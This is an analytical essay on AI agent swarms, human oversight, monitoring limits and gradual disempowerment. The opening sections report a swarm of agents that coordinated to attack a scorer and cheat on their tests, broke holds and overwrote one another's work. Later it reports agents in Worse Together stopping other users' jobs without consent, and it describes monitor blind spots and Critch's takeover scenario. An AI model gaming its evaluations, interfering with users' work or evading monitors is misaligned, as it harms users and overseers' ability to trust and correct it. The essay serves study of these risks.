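In CBS News's *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compared swarms to bees and said that a bee colony "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". The comparison fits the swarm's division of labour, but each agent in the swarm had its own test to pass, while a worker bee normally has no offspring of her own to favour. List and Pettit's conditions give a more exact comparison.

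| A group agent would have | Evidence that the swarm had it | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements about how things are | Agents pooled results and dropped some theories that failed | They had no general procedure for settling what was true |
| Aims that guide its actions | Hundreds worked on one project and changed methods when blocked | Nearly all wanted the result for their own tests |
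| A way to stay consistent | Owners, holds, vetoes and precedents | Agents broke holds and overwrote one another's work |
| Views that cannot be read off from its members | Some agents gave up their own chances for the others | Many of these thought their chances were already gone |

The agents did correct some of their shared judgements. They first blamed memory errors for their machines' occasional restarts, and gave up this theory when other agents reported restarts without any memory problem. They later built a system to record when restarts happened. But they never corrected their mistaken belief about the scorer, on which most of their work depended. This was a good example of what Holme calls collective stupidity, because a group of 1,200 agents had the answers on the first night and then spent the next few days on a problem that did not exist.

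The swarm showed stronger signs of pursuing an aim than the two pricing programs did. When one approach failed, agents tried others, and when the agents running a project stopped, new ones sometimes took it over. But individual agents already had this aim. METR used an AI system to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR did not check this classification in detail. If it is roughly right, one could have predicted the swarm's aim from almost any member's aim.

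The best evidence of something more comes from agents that put their own tests at risk. Some experiments could produce useful information only after the agent that ran them had stopped, so a lone agent had no reason to try them. Coordinators recruited volunteers, sometimes with considerable pressure. One agent that had plenty of computation left eventually agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR thinks even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the swarm's results.

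War on the Rocks is right to warn against attributing loyalty or fear of death to the agents, even though this behaviour resembles loyalty. The quotation suggests that many volunteers had already seen an answer they thought would disqualify them, so they considered what they were giving up nearly worthless. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own experiment when it judged the risk to its test too high. Still, one agent whose reasoning leaned towards keeping its remaining allowance appears to have gone ahead because it had made a commitment and the result would be valuable to many others. This is close to List and Pettit's description of a member acting on the group's judgement against its own inclination.

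The swarm as a whole was therefore probably a large coalition whose members wanted the same thing for similar reasons, rather than a group agent. Some small teams inside it came much closer to being group agents. The team with the missing file assigned responsibilities, followed precedent and let its members object, and its rules restrained an agent that could have acted sooner. The swarm was not a superintelligence either, since it never found the general method of cheating it was looking for.

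The incident supports Schneider's argument only in part. It confirms that agents can coordinate on a large scale even though nobody designed them to. But OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they treated one another's messages as instructions. All the agents also came from one company, so we can learn little from the attack about what rival companies' services would do together.

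It also leaves open how much of the unity came from organisation. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The same explanation may apply to the attack. If one copy will join when it has an impossible task and sees others joining, most copies in that position will join. The 700 agents may have been closer to one model making the same decision 700 times than to a group deciding together.

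These explanations predict different outcomes for a swarm in which half the agents run on another developer's model. If the unity came mainly from sameness, the swarm should split, with each half making its own characteristic choice. If it came from organisation, the agents on the other model should learn the rules, accept assignments and behave much like the rest.

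## What people can still decide when AI agents do the work

People can hold very different positions in relation to a swarm, whether it acts as one agent or as many. Suppose a city council has 1,000 AI agents draft next year's budget. The agents forecast costs, bargain with one another on behalf of the city's departments and produce 3,000 lines of spending. The council may promise to keep a "human in the loop", but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that this phrase covers people who see different information, with different delays and workloads. At least seven roles are possible:

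| Role | Example | What the person must know | When they must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | A resident says she needs the late bus | What she wants, and what the city would give up for it | Before the agents start drafting |
| Setter of goals | The council limits the tax rise to 3% and rules out closing libraries | What the city needs and can afford | Over weeks, and again when circumstances change |
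| Approver of single actions | The treasurer confirms each contract | What the contract does and whether the city can cancel it | Within minutes, or the agents wait |
| Auditor | An accountant checks how the agents got their figures | How to read a reliable record of their work | Before the damage becomes permanent |
| Holder of a veto | The mayor can reject the whole budget | What is wrong with it, and what happens without one | Before the budget takes effect |
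| One voter among many | A councillor votes on the final draft | How the options differ | By the day of the vote |
| Beneficiary without a say | A child rides the late bus | Nothing | Never |

Leila cleans offices and takes the late bus home. She is a source of preferences if the agents setting the budget ask her about the bus, or if they look at ticket sales instead, although these show how many people use the bus but not how badly they need it. Either way, she influences the budget without choosing anything. If the agents ignore her and keep the bus for some other reason, she is a beneficiary without a say, and she can do nothing if they cancel it the next year.

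Some of the other roles are weaker than they sound. An approver who sees only the overall plan can't catch a wrong figure in one line. If rejecting the budget means that nobody gets paid in April, the mayor will sign almost any budget. The power of a vote depends on who else has one. If the council gave 40 agents a vote each alongside its nine members, the agents could outvote all nine by agreeing with each other, as copies of one model often would.

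Only the person who sets the goals has the first part of human agency, the ability to set aims. People who approve, vote or veto choose between options that somebody else has prepared. Auditors choose nothing, but they look for mistakes, which someone has to find before the city can reverse them.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people should care less about controlling machines than about getting what they want. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. People can lose control at a lower level and still keep it at a higher one. For example, a council that couldn't explain any of its budget could still be in control if it wanted affordable buses, got them, and could change its mind. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example through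 a disruption to the food supply.

This is a sensible way to think about delegation, but how much people decide also depends on where the goals come from. If the agents also wrote the briefing that the council used to choose its goals, the council could set and achieve goals while deciding little.

### Ashby's law and the case against human oversight

According to a well-known argument, people can't keep control even at the higher levels, because a swarm can act in more ways than people can respond to. The argument relies on the law of requisite variety, which Ashby (1956) derived from a simple game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. One player, the disturbance, picks a row in a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator wants the same outcome every time.

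In the hard version of the game, no column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that always makes the same move gets a different outcome for every disturbance. With nine rows and three columns, even perfect play leaves at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. To get down to one, the regulator would need nine moves. If variety, V, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

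V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

Suppose the budget can go wrong in 1,024 ways, which is 10 bits of variety, and the council has four responses, which is 2 bits. At least 8 bits remain, so the council must accept at least 256 different results. Adding agents increases the number of ways the budget can go wrong but gives the council no new responses.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of safeguard for a fleet of agents, because the audit happens once while the fleet keeps producing new behaviour. The paper bases this argument on Ashby's law but does not present it as a proof. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may work faster than anyone can monitor, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail once an agent has done something irreversible.

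### Regulating at a coarser level

The best reply to this argument is in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* itself. Ashby sets a puzzle about a butler expecting one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only gin and sherry to satisfy whichever guest comes, because sherry suits both men. He needs fewer responses than there are guests because some differences between guests don't matter to him.

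Ashby adds this to the law. If each response gives the same outcome for k different disturbances, then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(regulator)

Suppose each of the council's four responses deals equally well with 256 of the 1,024 problems. An order to stay within budget, for example, works the same way whether a department has overspent on road salt or on software. Then log k is 8 bits, and the minimum is 10 − 8 − 2 = 0. The law no longer rules out full control, though the council must still recognise which kind of problem it has. A reserve fund would also help, because it absorbs disturbances without anybody having to respond. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for such buffers.

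The argument from Ashby's law is therefore not a general proof that people can't oversee a system more varied than themselves, but it does show what they give up when they do. A council that looks only at totals has decided that the differences within them don't matter, and the late bus may be one of those differences. Leila's best chance is to get the council to check the bus too.

Another reply, from Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from Ashby's Law* (2020), is that although people are also bound by the law, they can revise their picture of a system. This is why engineers can usually repair automatic controls that fail in a situation nobody planned for. That was a good point about the fixed control software of 2020, but it is weaker for AI agents, which can also change their approach when it fails.

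### What machine help must guarantee

People can also use machines to add to their own variety. In *The CASE Framework* (2026), machines absorb the variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, similarly proposes that people write the rules and software applies them at machine speed. The proposal is limited to routine compliance, such as detecting fraud, and excludes decisions about criminal justice or medical coverage.

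It is easy to see why people need such help. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At one minute each, reading them would take

70,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,170 hours

or about 29 working weeks for one person. Thirty people could finish in five eight-hour days, but each would have read only a thirtieth of the conversation, and somebody would have to put the pieces together.

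Reading a random 1% of the 70,000 messages would take one person less than 12 hours. If 500 of the messages discussed a forbidden plan, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only ten did, the chance would be about 10%. A person can therefore use sampling to learn what agents commonly do, but would probably miss a dangerous plan that few messages mention.

A machine could read every message, but the council could rely on it only if it measures the right thing, its findings lead to action, and its warnings arrive in time. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* requires a measurable condition, a sensor that can detect it, a rule that specifies the response, and an intervention that carries it out. A monitor that records spending but not bus times can't protect the late bus. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that a regulator fails if corrective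 signals reach it too slowly, however good its decisions are.

The monitor must also make different mistakes from the agents it watches. Suppose the agents make 1,000 errors and an independent monitor misses 10% of them, or 100. If the monitor is a copy of the same model and shares the blind spot behind 600 of the errors, it misses those 600 and 10% of the other 400, for a total of 640. Finally, people need to be able to check the monitor. The accountant could hide 50 known errors in the draft and count how many the monitor reports, which takes far less time than reading the draft.

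### Whether a human check improves the result

Even when people have time to check an AI system's work, they may not improve it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's.

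MIT Sloan (2024) announced a study as the first large meta-analysis of how well people and AI perform together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. It did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. So AI usually helped people, but either the person or the AI alone would usually have done better than the two together.

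The averages combine gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

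Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time on both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People judging the reviews scored 69%, which is what they would have scored by choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's, following the AI 78% of the time. They would have scored 88% if they had always known which answer to trust and if their errors had been independent of the AI's. The same limit for birds is 95%, and people came fairly close to it.

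A common worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people often rely too heavily on AI in this way, but sometimes ignore it because they dislike automation. Automation bias can't explain why people who saw the AI's suggestions on hotel reviews scored below the AI's own 73%, because accepting every suggestion would have matched that score. They must have overridden the AI in the wrong places. But a person who accepts every suggestion is no safeguard, because they catch none of the AI's mistakes.

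The treasurer can approve a bad contract or block a good one. Suppose the agents send her 1,000 contracts, 20 of which contain a serious error. If she catches half of these but also blocks 5% of the sound ones, she stops 10 bad contracts and 49 good ones. Her review is worthwhile if a bad contract would ruin the city and blocking a good one only wastes an afternoon, but not if the two mistakes do similar harm. She should therefore spend her time on decisions the city can't reverse, such as building a bridge, and let the agents order paper without her.

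*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also recommends confirmation before irreversible or high-impact actions. So that other work can continue, software would trace which actions depend on the one awaiting approval. While the treasurer studied the bridge contract, the agents would hold off on the road diversion, which depends on it, and keep working on the libraries. The paper also repeats the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing.

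The treasurer's skill may also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, but that the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A treasurer who has never drafted a budget will struggle to notice what is missing from one. If the results on relative ability still hold, her checks would become less effective over time even if the agents didn't improve.

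It is not certain that these findings hold. The results varied greatly between experiments, and about 85% of them concerned choices from a fixed list. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations, but with only 34 results this could be due to chance. Explanations of the AI's reasoning and statements of its confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

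Cui and Yasseri are more hopeful about combining people and AI because they think people supply context, care and responsibility that AI lacks. Some of their claims about AI's limits, such as its inability to interpret nuances of language, have become less convincing since 2024. Their point about responsibility still holds because it doesn't depend on whether people or AI are more accurate.

The experiments also measured performance on tasks with a standard for success, such as identifying fake hotel reviews. There is no such standard for deciding whether a city should run a late bus or repave a square. The evidence is a reason to let agents forecast what the bus will cost, if they do that better than people, but not to let them decide whether Leila's journey home is worth the money.

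Newer systems need new tests of human oversight that do more than confirm that an approval button exists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and whether the system recovers.

### When every user has a separate agent

People could also keep a say if each had their own agent. Leila's agent would argue for the late bus while a shopkeeper's agent argued for the square. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when agents that serve different people draw on the same limited resource. They compared a single coordinator that served everybody with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could exchange messages in only some of these teams.

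The study covered up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers shared a budget of computing power that was too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers wanted their repairs added to a shared project before a deadline, but the machines that test repairs could not handle them all in time.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which had to move a routine patient to make room for each of them.
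- Groups of friends or travellers ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them had a particular request.

Each request was easy enough for one agent, so any difference should come from coordination. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the first three settings. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible result. The clinic rows give the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

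| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team with messages | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software repairs | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83.3 | 71.1 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as teams that exchanged messages, and teams that didn't exchange messages rarely fulfilled it. In the clinic, the gap between coordinator and team was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the facts were scattered, its coordinator succeeded in 92.6% of cases and its team in 56.9%.

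The teams failed for different reasons in each setting. In the computing task, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. The programmers' agents mostly failed to put the most valuable repairs first. In the clinic, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the scattered cases that the Opus 5 team missed, but the patient still had no appointment in time. Many agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient.

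With all but one model, silent clinic teams did at least as well as teams that could exchange messages. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could talk. The silent agents could still coordinate indirectly by reading shared patient notes, a form of stigmergy. In the computing task, which had no such notes, silent teams with the Claude models achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value.

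The group orders failed largely because agents often ordered before a request had entered their context. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had it in context before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Agents also frequently removed items that another user had asked for, or made unsupported claims about people. An AI judge flagged such claims in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, but the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.

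### Instructions that closed the gap

Paliskara and colleagues were able to fix much of this, but each setting needed a different fix. At the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both teams then beat their coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2%. The coordinators were not given these instructions, which might have helped them too.

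For the software repairs, the researchers gave every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader that announced which repair to drop. The teams then reached 97% of the possible value, more than the coordinators did. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader, as long as they knew the order of priority.

Adding a leader always helped in the computing task. When the leader was told to put the most valuable work first, groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but groups of sixteen did not.

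A software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages helped with the group orders, while having a leader made no difference. In reruns of cases where the request had been lost, the rule fixed 73.1% with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Rerunning the cases without the rule fixed 45.5% and 30.3%, so only the difference is evidence for the rule.

These remedies depended on someone knowing what was wrong and having the authority to change it. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces that arise on their own may have neither a leader nor extra guidance. The scenarios also allowed useful compromises, so agents may do worse when their users want incompatible things.

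### Group results and personal representatives

Whether the coordinator's success is a reason to give up personal agents depends on what counts as success. In the computing task, the researchers assigned a value to every job and scored the total, so a group could do well by abandoning one person's work altogether. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it. The higher total doesn't help Leila if another agent stopped her job.

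There the group's result conflicted directly with the individual's say, but this was not so in the group orders, because the score measured whether one person got what she had asked for, and the shared coordinator served her better than her own agent did. Having her own agent did her little good if the agent placing the order hadn't read her agent's messages. The rule that blocked early orders in effect gave her a right to be heard before the decision.

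These scores don't capture one disadvantage of a coordinator. If it misjudges how much the late bus matters, no other agent has the job of objecting. Whoever writes its instructions also decides whose wishes count most. With separate agents, Leila at least has one that is supposed to take her side.

The results of the computing task suggest a compromise. Some leaders controlled every job, while others could only give advice and left each user's agent free to act. Teams with either kind of leader did better than the leaderless team at every size. A city could let each district keep its own agent and appoint another to recommend how to divide the money. It would need to check whether advice still works when a district that follows it would lose a library.

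Somebody would also have to decide which repairs take priority. Four repairs can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the release manager's decision contained less than five bits of information, yet telling the agents about it removed most of the gap. This is an example of regulation at a coarser level, because the manager needed to know which repairs mattered most but didn't need to read the agents' messages or understand every repair.

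### A forecast from before ChatGPT

Whether people will get to make such decisions depends partly on how companies design AI systems. In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists whether the systems of 2035 would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports that 56% said no and 44% said yes.

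The respondents were not a random sample, so the figures describe only the people who answered. The question also combines several roles, so someone who expected people to set goals but not to approve individual actions could reasonably have chosen either answer. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the more important question would be which humans are in control.

Many pessimists expected people to give up control for convenience. Paul Jones, a retired professor of information science, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. Heather Roff, who studies military technology, wrote that people become lazy about monitoring automated systems and trust them too much. These are informed opinions about automation bias, not measurements. Optimists expected regulation and better design, and Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist, thought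 people would find new kinds of decisions to make.

A later Elon University poll found that the public was worried too. According to The Center Square's *Elon poll*, more than half of 1,005 American adults expected AI to do more harm than good to a set of 12 human capacities, including the sense of individual agency. The poll measures concern and is weak evidence of what will happen by 2035.

The respondents in 2022 disagreed most directly about incentives. Some thought companies would protect human agency because customers would demand it, and others thought powerful companies had little reason to. The first group may be right about failures that customers can see. If an agent orders the wrong meal, the customer can switch to another company's agent. But if it never shows her a cheaper flat or a better job, she won't know she has a reason to complain.

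## The argument that people lose influence without any takeover

A shop owner who replaces her bookkeeper with an AI agent gives up very little, and so does the next shop owner who does the same. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that millions of such choices could leave people with no real say over the society they live in. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through step-by-step replacement of human work and decisions, without a seizure of power. No AI system has to rebel, and each may do exactly what its user asked. The argument has four premises:

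1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour, thought and consent.
2. AI systems can come to replace people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people and penalises those who don't.
4. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose influence over society as a whole, and that the loss could be effectively irreversible.

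People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without meaning to, because a factory has to pay enough to attract workers and an army has to give orders that soldiers will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society run without it.

### The economy, the state and culture

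In the United States, household spending equals about 70% of gross domestic product (the value of everything the country produces in a year), and payment for labour equals about 60%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI systems did the work, the money would mostly go to whoever controlled them.

People could lose influence this way without becoming poorer. Suppose households spend 70 in an economy worth 100. If their spending doubles to 140 while the economy grows to 2,000, they can buy twice as much, but their share falls from 70% to 7%. Most production then serves other buyers, such as companies building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run companies outbid them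 for land and energy.

States need people as taxpayers, as soldiers and police, and as officials and judges. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that taxes wages has a reason to educate workers, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has a reason to avoid orders they would refuse. Both reasons would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing. Elections could continue, but politicians might depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

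Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so culture has depended on people, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, recommend and read ideas, an idea might spread because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these posts and articles entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so this is at most a mild early case.

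### How one loss leads to another

Anyone with power in one of the three systems can use it to gain power in another, so the systems may fail to correct each other even though states regulate companies and voters choose governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades influencing both laws and attitudes to smoking. A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, the payments protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

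Public opinion could restrain both companies and states, but AI can distort that too. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns about swarms that imitate a community of people. The paper, as quoted by ScienceBlog, defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied styles, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of such voices and use millions of small tests to find the most persuasive messages, according to the University of British Columbia's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026).

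CASA's *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, from a research cluster in Bochum, describes the main danger as going beyond false claims to synthetic consensus, the illusion that everyone is saying the same thing. Suppose 200 residents discuss online whether to close their library, with 130 against closure and 70 in favour. If one operator adds 150 invented residents who favour closure, a reader who takes them for separate people will count that operator's opinion 150 times and see 220 of 350 voices, or 63%, in favour.

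Schroeder and colleagues warn about what such swarms could do, but do not measure their effect on an election. Their article also concerns people who use AI to gain influence over other people, whereas gradual disempowerment needs no malicious operator. It supports the fourth premise because people losing influence would have to notice the loss and agree on a response, and false agreement makes both harder.

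### The production web

In a scenario that the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021, people lose influence mainly because of competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another until they need nobody else. The table lists the decisions in the order of the story, with the last point at which people could reverse each one. Critch explicitly states only the final point; the others are inferences from his account.

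| Stage | What happens | Last chance to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption | Companies buy software that recommends business decisions and find that it can manage staff directly | A company can cancel while it still has managers |
| 2. Competition | Companies that keep human managers fall behind | No company can go back alone, but a law or an agreement could bring them all back |
| 3. Trade | Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with each other and use robots to build what they need | Outside suppliers can refuse to deal until the web no longer needs them |
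| 4. Staff | Software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages | Companies can rehire people until their skills are gone |
| 5. Money | Companies adopt digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow | Regulators can follow the money until it leaves the banks |
| 6. Oversight | Directors can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them, and courts see no harm because goods are cheap | Directors can change course while they understand enough to know what to order |
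| 7. Dependence | People realise that the companies' aims threaten their survival | None, because people need the companies' goods and the facilities are well defended |

The companies then gradually exhaust things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

Most of the early decisions make sense for the people who make them, but reversing them requires more and more people to act together. At the first stage, one manager could cancel the software, but by the second, only an industry or a government could. In one version, governments can eventually shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

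Critch also tells versions of the story in which different actors play each part. Software may replace engineers before managers, or banks may automate to keep up. Governments may demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same, so he compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which arrives no matter who is in front. In his fastest version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and begin building defended facilities within six months, before people can organise opposition.

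The story is weakest between the sixth and seventh stages. If the software serves a company's directors, and the directors want clean water, it is unclear why the software would help use up the water. Perhaps the directors tell the software to stop consulting them, because companies that pause for meetings lose deals. The software would then be following instructions while making more and more trade-offs that the directors dislike.

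Whether competition forces directors to do this depends on the cost of looking after people. Suppose two automated companies start with equal wealth and each earns 20% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends 1% of its wealth each year on what people want, so it grows at 19%. After 50 years, the first is about 1.5 times as large, and the second still holds 40% of their combined wealth. If looking after people costs 10% a year instead, the first ends up about 78 times as large and the second holds little more than 1%. The third premise is therefore much stronger if involving people greatly slows a company's growth, as it might when every approval takes a day and rivals act in seconds.

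### Whether dependence protects people

The first premise needs qualifying, because a society can depend on people's labour without serving them. Slaveholders relied on enslaved people's work and treated them brutally. A society can also serve people whose labour it doesn't need, as democracies do when they pay pensions. Labour seems to protect people mainly when they can organise and withhold it, and laws and sympathy protect them too. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need workers, most of whom have an interest in pensions because they have parents and expect to retire.

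Oil states are closer to a real test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because most of their citizens are reasonably well off but cannot choose their ruler.

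Norway also has large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. Income that doesn't depend on citizens may therefore do more to stop democracy from developing than to destroy it once it exists. But Norway is only a partial counterexample, because its government still needs people as workers, police and officials, and AI could also remove that need.

### Work, ownership, votes and loyal assistants

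Economists have a reason to doubt that people would run out of work. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 contracts or 50 garden designs, while Nora can produce one contract or five designs in an hour. A company that is short of computing should use it for contracts and buy its designs from Nora.

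But her five designs save the company only six minutes of computing, so it won't pay her more than those six minutes cost. If computing costs $100 an hour, Nora can earn at most $10 an hour. If the price then falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect for a fixed AI task, her maximum will be about 63 cents an hour two years later. Comparative advantage guarantees that Nora has something to sell, but she may not earn enough to live on. She would do better if customers specifically wanted a human designer, or if computing stayed expensive. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse before machines can do every task, so a few years of rising wages would not refute the argument.

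People without jobs could still have influence as owners, since a company's profits belong to its shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners can therefore lose influence when the rest of the economy grows. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, over generations, and many of them stayed rich. A bigger problem with the ownership objection is that most people own few shares or none, so relying on ownership would leave influence with a minority.

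Voters could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds, which the argument doesn't rule out. This would be easiest early, while governments still need workers. But a vote is of little use if voters can't tell what the government is doing, or if the systems that carry out its policies are too complex for elected politicians to direct. Voting is therefore a strong objection to the argument for the near future, but a weaker one as states automate.

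A loyal AI assistant might help with that complexity by following public affairs and negotiating for its user. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates. But an assistant can't supply bargaining power its user lacks. If nobody needs Nora's work and she owns nothing, her assistant has little to offer on her behalf.

Assistants may also change what people express. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well than work by a person alone. People could then lose influence even though every team included a person.

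### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. New methods can appear quickly, but companies need time to turn them into reliable products, and organisations need time to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI systems.

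*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar outlook, in which AI takes over existing tasks while labour, capital and sovereign states remain relevant. In some versions, people keep taking part in the economy "if only as consumers". This is consistent with much of what Kulveit and colleagues argue, because people would have purchasing power but little direct say in what companies do.

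Slow diffusion would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, which would make the early stages of the production web less dangerous. It doesn't refute the argument, because the predicted loss of influence is already gradual. If competition keeps removing people from decisions, slower adoption only delays the result. The disagreement is about whether people will keep directing and checking once AI systems can do that too.

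*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that they assume, openly or tacitly, that technology keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable, because mass unemployment could provoke strikes, unrest or strict laws, any of which might slow AI development. The assumption is more plausible if people stay prosperous, since they would then have less reason to protest.

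### How much work one AI company has delegated

AI companies are a good place to look for early evidence, because they have access to the best models and strong reasons to use them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

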